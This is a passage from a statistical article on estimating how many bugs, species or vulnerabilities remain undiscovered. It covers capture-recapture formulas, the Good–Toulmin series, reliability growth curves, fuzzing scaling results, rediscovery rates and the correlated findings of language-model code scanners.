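Estimates can differ more when the models' predictions match only approximately. In another of Link's examples, two standard families of curves for the chances of capture predict almost the same record from five occasions, and only an extremely large sample could distinguish them. If 100 animals are caught, one curve implies 83 uncaught and the other 156. Link had warned a year earlier, in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2003), that reasonable models can disagree about the population size in this way even with very large samples. In response, Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini gave conditions in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (2006) under which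 the data do determine the size within a chosen family of curves. But the counts in Link's examples cannot show which family to choose.

Many published totals therefore depend on which curve researchers fit to the data. Gotelli and Colwell describe an inventory of ants in a Costa Rican rainforest that had recorded 435 species. Fitting a log-normal curve to the species' abundances gives an estimate of 21 undetected species, for a total of 456. After nearly 30 years, the survey was still adding one or two species a year, which is consistent with that total but also with a much larger one.

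### What a lower bound is good for

Link later concluded that, without strong assumptions, the counts provide essentially no information about the number unseen. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, calls this too pessimistic. One of Mao's examples uses real data on 271 people, of whom 187 appeared in the records once, 56 twice and 28 three times. If the population consists of two groups that differ in their chance of being recorded, 209 or 297 people could be missing from the records, and both numbers fit the counts exactly. The counts can still be used to estimate a minimum, which is 208 by Chao's formula for three occasions.

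A minimum can be enough for a decision. Mao imagines a study that has observed 20,000 people who inject drugs in Los Angeles. If health officials learn with 95 percent confidence that there are at least 30,000, they can plan for the extra 10,000 even if nobody can give a maximum. In the invented search, the lower end of the interval is 75 bugs, so a manager who has fixed 60 has good reason not to declare the program clean. That would still be true if the program had the 10,000 hidden bugs.

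The upper end, 154, is much less reliable. The interval accounts for chance variation in the observed counts but not for the gap between the lower bound and the true total, so it limits the total only if the missing bugs are about as likely to turn up as the singletons. Some estimates that appear to give the total also estimate only a lower bound. Farcomeni and Tardella show in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that a standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the undetected fraction converges to the highest lower bound that the data can support.

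Chao and Colwell also use the estimate for planning. By their formulas, the tester in the example would need about 1,700 more runs to find 90 percent of the estimated 97 bugs, and about 7,800 more to reach the point where no singletons are expected to remain. Another 100 runs would therefore fall far short of either goal. Both figures are probably too low, because the formulas assume that the missing bugs are all about equally likely to be found.

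Comparing sites needs more care, because one site's lower bound may be close to the truth while another's is far below it. At Barrington Tops, the estimated totals are 36.3 bird species in the north (interval 29.1 to 68.8) and 46.5 in the south (interval 40.3 to 69.8). The intervals overlap too much to show that the south has more species in total. Chao and Colwell therefore recommend comparing samples at equal coverage, where the species on each list account for the same estimated share of all detections. For any share up to about 93 percent, the southern site has significantly more species. This comparison doesn't require estimating how many very rare species either site has.

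## How much a larger budget would find

No method can put an upper limit on the number of bugs the invented search missed. But a tester planning another 1,000 runs only needs to estimate how many new bugs those runs would find. The average would be below about 30, because each run starts with about a 3 percent chance of finding a new bug and that chance falls with every new find. In 1956, Good and Toulmin showed in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage* how to correct for this fall using the numbers of items found twice, three times and so on.

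### The Good–Toulmin series

Let λ again be the number of times the search so far was expected to find a particular kind, and let the extra runs be r times as many as the runs already made. The search so far misses the kind with probability e^(−λ), and the extra runs find it with probability 1 − e^(−rλ). The expected number of new kinds is therefore

Σ e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−rλ)).

The bracket expands into rλ − (rλ)²/2! + (rλ)³/3! − … Multiplying the i-th term by e^(−λ) gives, apart from its sign, rⁱ times λⁱe^(−λ)/i!, which is the chance that the first search finds the kind exactly i times. Adding up over all kinds gives

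r E[f1] − r² E[f2] + r³ E[f3] − …

The tester can put the observed counts in place of the expected ones. For another 1,000 runs, r is 1 and so is every power of r, and the forecast is

The estimated number of new bugs is 30 − 12 + 6 − 4 + 2 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 20.

The first term is the naive guess of 30, and the others correct it. For another 500 runs, r is 0.5 and the forecast is about 13.

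For Corbet's butterflies, the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − … comes to 75 new species in another two years, if it stops at the term for species caught 15 times. Fisher's curve gives about 94. Good and Toulmin also considered a language teacher who picks vocabulary from a sample of text and is deciding whether to count more. In one example, a list of 2,048 words had an expected coverage of 87.3 percent, and they forecast that a sample twice as large would let the teacher reach the same coverage with 1,780 words.

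Orlitsky and colleagues prove that, for a doubled search, the variance of the forecasting error is at most about the number of kinds already found plus the number of new ones expected. In the example that is 60 + 20 = 80, so the typical error is at most about 9 bugs. The forecast of 20 is rough because the counts are small, and in a larger search the error would be a smaller share of the forecast.

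For budgets up to double the original, no other estimator can do much better than the series in the worst case. Eriksson proves that the worst-case mean squared error of the series is at most twice that of any other estimator. Eriksson also gives the first mathematically justified prediction intervals for the series. Previously, practitioners estimated a distribution from the record, simulated further searches from it and relied on the spread of the results, without proof that it was about right.

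### Beyond twice the data

If the tester triples the data with 2,000 extra runs, r is 2 and its powers grow quickly. The singletons contribute 60 and the doubletons −48, but the bug found 48 times now contributes −2⁴⁸, so the forecast is about minus 281 trillion new bugs. If the search had found that bug 49 times, the forecast would have been about plus 563 trillion. Even with 1,100 extra runs, which slightly more than double the data, the forecast is about minus 80.

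The series is still unbiased, so its enormous errors in each direction would cancel out over many repetitions of the search, but the tester has only one search. An obvious remedy is to leave out the common bugs by cutting the series short, but the estimate then depends heavily on where it is cut. In the example, stopping after one to seven terms gives 60, 12, 60, −4, 60, −4 and 124 respectively. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that any fixed stopping point gives a badly wrong answer for some distributions.

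These sums swing above and below a plausible value, so averaging them should help. Suppose the tester tosses a coin four times and stops the series after as many terms as there are heads. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four heads are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 sixteenths, so the average forecast is

(1 × 0 + 4 × 60 + 6 × 12 + 4 × 60 + 1 × (−4))/16 = 34 new bugs.

This is the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator. Orlitsky and colleagues give formulas for the number of tosses and the chance of heads, which give these four fair tosses for 1,000 runs and r = 2. An older recipe, with six tosses of a coin that lands heads a third of the time, also gives a forecast of 34 bugs. The standard error is about 15 bugs, and the average can also be biased. For the observed numbers, the general bound on the typical error from both causes is about 40 bugs, which is more than the forecast.

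The older method comes from Good and Toulmin, who summed the series using Euler's technique for oscillating series. They thought it was practical up to about five times the original sample, but they could not find a useful bound on the error and advised caution. *Estimating the number of unseen species: How many words did Shakespeare know?* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) showed that Euler's technique amounts to averaging the partial sums with weights based on coin-toss probabilities, and tried it on a much larger record.

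Shakespeare's known works contain 884,647 words. Efron and Thisted counted every distinct string of letters as a separate word, so "girl" and "girls" are two. They found 31,534 distinct words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. The plain series predicts that an equal amount of newly discovered Shakespeare would contain 11,430 new words, with a standard error of 178. A curve of Fisher's type predicts 11,483. Both forecasts assume that the new works resemble the old ones, and Efron and Thisted warn that the forecasts would not hold for a collection of business letters.

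For ten times as much new text, the methods part company. Smoothing with nine terms gives 45,188 new words, with a standard error of about 4,000. With 19 terms it gives 53,867, with a standard error of about 700,000. The fitted curve gives 57,704. To see how much the record itself could settle, Efron and Thisted used a computer to search for the set of word frequencies that would yield the fewest new words while still reproducing the observed counts to within about one standard deviation. They then searched for the set that would yield the most:

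| New text, as a multiple of the known works | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

The lower bound hardly moves beyond ten times the original data, while the upper bound keeps rising. Efron and Thisted concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in his works. They also concluded that the word counts give very little information about what more than ten times the data would add, unless one assumes a curve.

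### How far ahead a forecast can reach

For 40 years, nobody had proved a bound on the error of such forecasts when r is above 1, until Orlitsky and colleagues did. They measure the error as a fraction of the number of extra runs and prove that, for any distribution, the mean square of this fraction is at most a constant times n^(−1/r), where n is the number of runs already made. This bound shrinks toward zero as n grows, provided that r grows more slowly than the logarithm of n.

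They also prove that no method can forecast beyond this logarithmic range, apart from constant factors. Suppose a program has at most k bugs, each appearing in a given run with probability at least 1/k. Several times k runs would find nearly all of them, so a forecast for that many runs is in effect an estimate of the total. But theorists had already proved that no method can reliably estimate such a total from many fewer than k/log k runs. A method that could reliably forecast much further than log k times its data would be able to do so, which is a contradiction.

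The logarithm is about 7 for a thousand runs and 14 for a million, so a search a thousand times as long supports a forecast only about twice as far ahead, measured in multiples of the search's own length. Polyanskiy and Wu (2019), in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation*, found that for fixed r the best possible mean squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(r+1)). Halving the typical error therefore takes about 2^(r+1) times as many runs, which is 4 times as many for a forecast that doubles the data (r = 1), 16 times for r = 3 and about 1,000 times for r = 9. Their estimator has large constants in its guarantee and requires the order of the finds, which Corbet's table does not record. Eriksson proposes another that uses only the counts and has better guarantees at realistic sample sizes.

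These guarantees cover the worst distribution, and estimates can be more accurate on real data. Orlitsky and colleagues tested their estimator, the smoothed series, on the 31,999 words of *Hamlet*, of which 4,804 are distinct, on 1,221 samples of bacterial DNA from the forearms of six people, and on a million surnames drawn from the US census. In each case they used part of the data to estimate how many distinct items the whole contained. The smoothed series beat the estimators that ecologists use, including ACE and the jackknife, and was already reasonably accurate with a fifth of the data, which corresponds to r = 4. For *Hamlet*, it did about as well when the fifth came from the start of the play as when it came from words picked at random. In simulations where every kind was equally likely, however, ACE was exactly right, unlike the smoothed series.

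Ecologists often use a different extrapolation, known as the Chao–Jost formula, which cannot explode because it has a ceiling. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends it to software testers who want to know whether further fuzzing is worth the cost. For m extra runs, it predicts

f0 × [1 − (1 − f1/(n f0 + f1))ᵐ]

new kinds, where f0 is Chao's estimate of the unseen count. The fraction is the discovery probability shared out equally among the missing kinds, or about 0.08 percent each in the example. The formula predicts 21 new bugs from another 1,000 runs, almost the same as the 20 from the series. For 2,000 extra runs it predicts 30, against 34 from smoothing, and for unlimited runs 37.5. A companion formula puts the discovery probability after another 1,000 runs at 1.3 percent.

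The longer forecasts are probably too low, since Chao's estimate is only a minimum. The formula's forecasts remain stable however far ahead they reach because it assumes there are no very rare bugs, so their stability doesn't show that they are accurate.

### Fitting a curve to the slowdown

Software engineers have long used another approach, which starts from when bugs were found instead of from the counts. They plot the number of distinct bugs found against testing time, fit a curve called a reliability growth model, and extend it to predict later finds. The Goel–Okumoto model assumes that the program contains a finite number of bugs, a, and that each has the same chance of being found per unit of time. After n runs the expected number found is a(1 − e^(−bn)), which levels off at a. The Musa–Okumoto model assumes instead that each find lowers the rate of discovery by the same percentage.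 The expected number found is then c ln(1 + n/d), which grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit. Fisher's curve for the butterflies has the same logarithmic form.

A third candidate is a power law, or Zipf tail, in which the j-th most probable kind has a probability proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1. After R runs, the search has found most kinds with a probability above 1/R and few of the others. The cutoff is where j^α is roughly R, so the number of kinds found, D, grows as R^(1/α). Finding D kinds therefore takes about D^α runs. If α is 2, doubling the number of kinds found takes four times as many runs.

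The invented record has no dates, but the counts show how the search would have progressed on average. A random half of the runs would have missed each singleton with a chance of one half, each doubleton with a chance of one quarter, and so on. On average, 500 runs would therefore have found 60 − 30/2 − 12/4 − 6/8 − …, or about 41 bugs. The table shows what happens when all three curves pass through the totals at 500 and 1,000 runs:

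| Runs | Average from the record | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 26 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| 500 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 750 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2,000 | | 73 | 82 | 88 |
| 10,000 | | 77 | 139 | 214 |
| 100,000 | | 77 | 224 | 764 |

From 250 runs onward, all three curves stay within about two bugs of the recorded count. For 10,000 runs, they forecast 17, 79 and 154 new bugs. The first curve implies that testing is nearly finished, while the third implies that most of the bugs have yet to be found.

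The counts of how often each bug was found provide some evidence that the dates alone do not. If the program had 77 equally likely bugs, as the Goel–Okumoto curve implies, the search would have hit each about 1.5 times on average, and none would have turned up 48 times. The ceiling of 77 is also well below the 97 that Chao's method gives as a minimum. So a tester can discard that curve, even though it fits the totals. The choice between the other two is harder. The logarithmic curve implies about 30 singletons and 12 doubletons, as observed, and the power law implies 33 and 7. That favors the logarithmic curve slightly, but only for bugs about as rare as the singletons.

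Another 1,000 runs would help only a little in choosing between the three curves. The curves predict 13, 22 and 28 new bugs from those runs, and chance alone would move the count by about 5. The result could well be enough to distinguish the first curve from the third, but it might leave the second and third both plausible.

Efron and Thisted met the same problem with Shakespeare's vocabulary. Their fitted curve matched the counts for rare words almost perfectly, but it implied an infinite vocabulary, and they wrote that they knew the model "must ultimately fail."

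Eriksson nevertheless recommends a power law for forecasts beyond the logarithmic range, where some assumption is unavoidable. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of kinds found gives an estimate of the exponent, 1/α. Corbet had already noticed that this ratio seemed to stay constant as a collection grew. In the invented search it is 30/60, so α is 2. If the number of extra runs is r times the original number, the forecast is 60 × (√(1 + r) − 1) new bugs. This gives 25 for a doubled budget (r = 1) and 130 for a tenfold one (r = 9). The table's power law forecasts 154 for the tenfold budget because its exponent is slightly higher, at 0.55 instead of 0.5. Eriksson supplies error bounds and prediction intervals, but they hold only if the tail follows a power law.

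Avestimehr and colleagues derive the same cost law for AI systems that generate candidate discoveries and check them. The average cost per discovery grows as D^(α−1), so with α = 2 the average discovery costs ten times as much once the system has made ten times as many. Their proof also assumes that the sequence of search distributions is fixed in advance, and that neither the share of the system's candidates that are valid nor the share of valid candidates that the checker accepts falls toward zero. They extend the law to a model retrained on its own discoveries only when the retraining keeps pulling the model back toward a fixed starting distribution.

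### The cost of the next vulnerability

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of finds in real programs grows with computing power. They ran two greybox fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, for more than four years of processor time in total. LibFuzzer ran for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, with four repetitions, and on 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability, with 20 repetitions. AFL ran for 96 hours on five open-source programs and for 90 days on a sixth, the file parser libxml2, with ten repetitions.

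Böhme and Falk simulated running the fuzzers on more machines by dividing the time stamps in their records, so that six hours on one machine stood for 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead. In a small trial, 32 real greybox fuzzers that did not share their inputs did little better than 32 blackbox fuzzers, so new finds probably take more computing power than the study's figures suggest.

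Each doubling of the machines added a roughly constant number of finds. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, a straight line fitted to extra crashes against doublings accounted for 99 percent of the variation. For the vulnerabilities in the test suite, with one to 32 simulated machines, the figure was 97 percent. Böhme and Falk conclude that each new vulnerability requires exponentially more machines. In their hypothetical example, Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then finds five more in a month with 2.5 million. An attacker would then need about 250 million machines to find another five.

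Finding the same bugs faster requires less extra computing than finding new ones. With 512 machines, the time to reproduce 166 crashes fell from almost six hours to under a minute. But that result follows from dividing the time stamps by 512, so it is not separate evidence.

They attribute the constant gain to each bug going from almost certainly missed to almost certainly found within a few doublings. If the bugs' probabilities are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each doubling makes roughly the same number of additional bugs likely to be found. They simulated 1,000 kinds spread in this way over 32 doublings and got nearly a straight line. However, the model covers only blackbox fuzzers, and the experiments used greybox fuzzers.

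Although Böhme and Falk call this spread a power law, it leads to the logarithmic curve, not the D^α law. The difference matters for long forecasts. With the curves fitted to the invented search, doubling the finds from 139 bugs to 278 takes about 40 times as many runs under the logarithm and about 3.5 times as many under the power law. A good straight-line fit over a few doublings doesn't show which curve is right. If finds grew exactly as the square root of the number of machines, a straight line fitted against the number of doublings, from one machine to eight, would account for 98 percent of the variation.

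The AFL results were less regular. On three of the six programs, the number of inputs that AFL kept because they reached new behavior grew even more slowly than the logarithm. On the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more code than eight. But late in the libxml2 campaign, coverage rose unexpectedly. The full 90-day record had two phases, each very close to a straight line, and a forecast from the first would have missed the rise.

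When Böhme and Falk asked security practitioners on Twitter about the findings, several replied that the way to find new bugs is to build a better fuzzer. One pointed out that a fuzzer that knows the grammar of a program's input can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power. A curve fitted to the old fuzzer's results would not apply to such a fuzzer.

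## Estimating the remainder from two searches that overlap

When somebody else searches too, we can count the bugs that both searchers found, which is information that no curve fitted to the first search contains. Suppose a second tester searches the invented program without seeing the first tester's list of 60 bugs and finds 40 bugs, 24 of which are on that list. The first tester therefore found 60 percent of the second tester's bugs. If those 40 are a fair sample of all the bugs in the program, the first tester found about 60 percent of the total, so the total is about 60/0.6 = 100. Between them the testers have found 76 different bugs, so about 24 remain.

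If the searchers find n1 and n2 bugs and m bugs are on both lists, the estimated total is n1 × n2/m. Biologists use this formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count animals. The security researcher Dan Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, illustrates it with frogs in a pond. Somebody catches 41 frogs, bands them and lets them go, then catches 62 a week later and finds bands on six, which gives 41 × 62/6, or about 424 frogs. Chance can easily make a small overlap smaller, so the formula overestimates on average. Geer recommends (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 instead, which gives 377 frogs, and 99 bugs in the invented program.

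Geer wanted to know whether vulnerabilities, the bugs an attacker can exploit, are sparse or dense. Fixing one is a real improvement if a program has six, but hardly matters if it has 6,000.

The frog count assumes that banded frogs behave as before and mix with the rest, that the population doesn't change between catches, and that every frog is equally easy to catch. For bugs, this means the second tester must work on the same version of the program without knowing what the first one found. Somebody also has to recognize when two reports describe the same bug. Missing four of the 24 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 120.

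### Easy bugs and divided ground

The assumption that all bugs are equally easy to find is stricter than necessary. Let a be the first searcher's chance of finding a particular bug and b the second searcher's chance. The expected overlap is the sum of a × b over all N bugs, so with large counts the estimate comes to about

N × (average of a) × (average of b)/(average of a × b).

This equals N if the two searchers' chances are unrelated across bugs. That condition is met whenever one searcher has the same chance of finding every bug, even if the other's chances vary. If the bugs that are easy for one searcher are also easy for the other, the average of the products exceeds the product of the averages, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if each searcher tends to find the bugs that the other is likely to miss.

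Three very different programs could have produced the testers' record:

| Bugs in the program | First tester finds | Second tester finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all alike | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| 40 easy and 160 hard | 36 easy, 24 hard | 24 easy, 16 hard | 21.6 easy, 2.4 hard |
| 40 in the file parser and 40 in the network code | 40 parser, 20 network | 8 parser, 32 network | 8 parser, 16 network |

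The totals are 60, 40 and 24 in every row (on average, for the fractions), so the estimate is always 100, but the true number is 100, 200 or 80.

Geer describes a 1993 study in which Vander Wiel and Votta simulated such violations for design reviews at Bell Labs. They recommended sorting faults into groups of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. In the second program, this gives 36 × 24/21.6 = 40 easy bugs and 24 × 16/2.4 = 160 hard ones, which are the correct totals. But the tester has to know which bugs are hard, and the estimate for hard bugs would be very rough because the actual overlap would be only two or three bugs.

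If, for each bug, both searchers have the same chance a of finding it, any error not due to luck makes the estimate too low, because the average of a² across bugs is never less than the square of the average of a. If the searchers also find equal numbers of bugs, the formula gives the same answer as Chao2 for two runs. Like Chao's estimates, it cannot account for bugs that neither searcher has any real chance of finding.

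### Fixing the bugs between searches

Developers often fix the first tester's bugs before anyone searches again, so there is no overlap to count. Geer suggests another technique from wildlife biology for this case, the removal method, which needs two searches of equal effort. Suppose each search finds the same share p of the bugs present at the time. The first finds n1 = pN. The second has only N − n1 bugs left to look for and finds n2 = p(N − n1), which is n1(1 − p). So p is (n1 − n2)/n1, and

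N = n1/p = n1²/(n1 − n2).

In Geer's example, a first hunt removes 78 frogs from a pond and a second removes 57, which implies that the pond held about 290 frogs at the start. For the invented program, the Good–Toulmin series forecast 20 new bugs from another 1,000 runs. If that forecast proved correct, the removal method would give an estimate of 60²/(60 − 20) = 90 bugs in total.

The drop from n1 to n2 replaces the overlap because it estimates how many of the fixed bugs the second search would have found again. The method is therefore also biased downward when some bugs are easier to find than others. The first search removes the easy bugs, so the second finds far fewer, and the program seems to have fewer bugs than it does. That is why the estimate of 90 is below the 97 from Chao1, which is itself a minimum.

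In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a 2026 post for the bug-bounty company HackerOne, Aggarwal and Singh apply the removal method to AI using two hypothetical examples. In the first, one team of human testers finds 80 vulnerabilities and a second team then finds 60 more, which implies a total of 80²/20 = 320. In the second, an AI system finds 800 and then 720 more, which implies 800²/80 = 8,000. They conclude that vulnerabilities were probably dense all along and that earlier methods could not reveal it. The post also gives real results from an AI search of Firefox, but none from a second search of equal effort.

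Even if the numbers were real, they would give only a very rough estimate of the total. If each count is Poisson, its variance is about equal to the count, so the difference of 80 has a standard error of √(800 + 720), or about 39, and a 95 percent range of 3.6 to 156. Dividing 640,000 by these limits gives a range of about 4,000 to about 180,000 vulnerabilities. If 800 and 720 were the true averages, the second search would match or beat the first about one time in 50, and the formula would then give infinity or a negative number.

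The human teams' figures are even less informative. Their difference is 20 with a standard error of about 12, so the range for the total starts at about 150 and has no upper limit. That range includes 8,000, so the two examples do not show that the AI system faced a larger total than the human teams did.

Counting an actual overlap gives a far more precise estimate. If two searches of the same unfixed program had each found 800 vulnerabilities with 80 in common, the estimate would again be 8,000, but the range would be about 6,600 to 10,200. A company that wants to know how many vulnerabilities remain should therefore have the second team search a copy of the program made before the fixes.

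The removal method is also sensitive to small differences in effort. If the AI system's second pass were 5 percent more effective than its first, it would find 756 vulnerabilities instead of 720, and the estimate would rise to about 14,500. New code that adds bugs between the passes also raises the estimate.

Geer notes that the patches for a large program amount to one long removal experiment, in which a steady flow of fixes might mean that flaws are dense. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, fitted reliability growth models to 30 months of vulnerabilities in version 2.2 of the operating system OpenBSD. Two models fitted acceptably, with estimates of about 4 and about 11 vulnerabilities remaining. Ozment warned that models that assume no depletion might also fit. Later work with more data confirmed that the rate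 of reports was falling, but found that the fall started later and was slower than the 2005 models predicted.

### How often two parties find the same vulnerability

Planned pairs of searches are rare, so most of the evidence on overlap comes from records of who reported what. Researchers collected it mainly for a policy debate about governments secretly keeping vulnerabilities for their own use, which leaves the public exposed if somebody else finds them. Ozment was responding to Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2004 that there are so many vulnerabilities that two people will seldom find the same one.

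Ozment went through Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which credited outside reporters for 182 vulnerabilities. Two or three people had independently reported 14 of these, or 7.7 percent. Ozment counted reports as independent only if at least one of the reporters had said, publicly or by email, that they had worked independently.

For the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) that a private group had collected over 14 years. By the end of that period, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 40 percent of the vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart also calculated what share of the stock outsiders would disclose in a given period after the owner had discarded everything already public. The median was 5.76 percent for a year and 0.87 percent for 90 days.

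Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all rated high or critical, in four open-source projects. They counted those that at least two different parties had reported:

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
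| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the paper gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. Many of Chrome's apparent duplicates turned out to be Google's own fuzzing system reporting the same bug repeatedly, or one person reporting a bug twice.

The studies differ partly in how long they allowed for a second find. Once a vendor releases a patch, people have little reason to report the flaw again. Microsoft usually released one in less than three months, and someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that an open-source project might take only seven days. The RAND data have no such cutoff, which helps explain how the total could reach 40 percent.

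RAND's 90-day rate is below 1 percent, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android after three months, so time does not explain the gap. The private group kept vulnerabilities that it could turn into working attacks, whereas the vendors' records include anything that qualified as severe. Harder or more valuable bugs may well have fewer finders. Figures from the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd are consistent with this, with duplicates making up 16.9 percent of its most severe class and 28.1 percent of the next. The studies also differ in who counts as a second finder. RAND's data include only outsiders whose discoveries became public, so a rival agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet would not appear.

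RAND's figure of 5.76 percent a year also depends on how it is calculated. Ablon and Bogart estimate separately that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average before an outsider discloses its vulnerability. If the risk is constant, as their model assumes, more than 13 percent of exploits would be lost each year, over twice the lower figure. The survival estimate leaves out exploits whose fate was uncertain, while the lower figure appears to count them as part of the stock. If the higher figure is used, the RAND estimate and that of Herr and colleagues largely agree on the yearly rate.

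Poor records lower the measured rates of overlap. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but OpenSSL's vulnerability list credits only Google's Neel Mehta.

None of these rates gives the number of vulnerabilities remaining. If the lists were independent, the 40 percent in the RAND data would estimate the share of all such vulnerabilities that the public had found in 14 years, but calculating the total would also require the number of comparable vulnerabilities the public found. Chao's formula does not give a minimum for the Chrome records either, because the patches prevented many second reports, which inflates the result. About 1,600 vulnerabilities had one report and roughly 156 had two, from which the formula would imply at least 8,200 more.

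Ozment's explanations for rediscovery are also reasons to doubt that searchers are independent. People use similar tools, concentrate on the same small security-critical parts of a program, and look for a new type of flaw once somebody has described it. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries. Herr and colleagues add that other researchers learn where to look from a run of finds by well-known ones.

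### When both searchers are language models

Running one model twice is the easiest way to get two lists, but the overlap may show only that the model is consistent. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models scan ten small JavaScript applications, five times each. They compared the results with 44 findings from a conventional code scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting matched 25 of the 44 and reported all 25 in every scan. Any two of its scans therefore give an estimated total of 25 × 25/25 = 25, which implies that nothing is left to find. That may be a good forecast of what more scans by the same model would find, but it is too low as an estimate of what is there, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 36.

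The models also made 161 distinct reports that were not on Snyk's list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of five identical scans and 24 appeared in two, so Chao2 would predict over 100 more such reports. But many were probably false alarms, and the formula counts a false alarm that appears in only one scan the same way as a rare bug. Somebody therefore has to verify the reports before using them in any of these formulas. Agreement between scans can't replace that check, because all 25 scans of one application reported a database flaw in a function that only logs the query and never runs it. In another application, all 25 reported a similar flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed and that is probably real.

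Evidence is mixed on whether different models find different things, and much of it concerns repairing known vulnerabilities. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) tested 13 models and agents, which together repaired 98 vulnerabilities. All 13 repaired only five of these, which the paper presents as a sign that the models complement one another. But one weak model is enough to keep that number low, and only 15 of the 98 were repaired by just one model. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found even less variety. Of 56 vulnerabilities given to 14 models, only two were repaired by exactly one model.

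For detection, *QuiLL* (2025) found that several models recognized largely the same vulnerabilities and that some vulnerabilities were missed by all of them. It suggests that the models do well on patterns common in their training and struggle with rare ones. If so, two models will tend to find the same easy bugs, as in the program with 40 easy bugs and 160 hard ones.

A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. They use it for two models that make the same mistake, but the algebra is identical for two searchers who find the same bug. If the searchers find shares p1 and p2 of all bugs, the share that both find is

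p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)),

where ρ is the correlation between their finds, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if their lists are identical. When both find the same share p, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is p/(p + ρ(1 − p)) times the true total. For a program with 100 bugs, it gives:

| Share each searcher finds | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 31 | 18 | 13 |
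| 30% | 81 | 63 | 46 | 36 |
| 60% | 94 | 86 | 75 | 67 |

The estimate is worst when the searchers have found little, which is also when a tester most needs it.

Nobody has measured ρ well for models hunting bugs in real programs, but researchers have measured it for other tasks. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.25. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 to be typical for human forecasters. Correlations may be higher in forecasting than in other tasks, because a surprising event makes everybody wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors,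 so the correlation may persist as models improve.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activations instead of their answers, one method gave an error correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If these values applied to two searchers who each find 30 percent of 100 bugs, the estimated total would be 54 for the same-family pair and 62 for the different-family pair. Pairing a model with a different kind of tool may work better. In the Snyk study, Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting found every command injection on the list but only 8 percent of the missing resource limits, which the conventional scanner lists systematically. Testers can measure the correlation directly only where they know the full list of bugs, for instance because they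 planted them.

An estimate from two language models that work separately is therefore best read as a rough minimum. If the models coordinate, the estimate can instead be far too high, because the overlap shrinks when a developer assigns different files to different agents or lets each agent see what the others have reported.

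## Fuzzing: from unseen code to the risk of an unseen bug

Most of the estimates so far require at least a few bugs to have been found. A fuzzer can run for a week without finding any, but its inputs will have reached thousands of different parts of the program, some of them only once. The STADS framework, which Böhme published in 2018, treats these parts as species, each test input as a trapped animal, and the set of inputs the fuzzer can generate as the fauna. Monitoring tools built into the program classify the inputs. AFL, for instance, identifies the path that each input takes through the program's branches, and AddressSanitizer makes the program crash when an input causes it to misuse memory.

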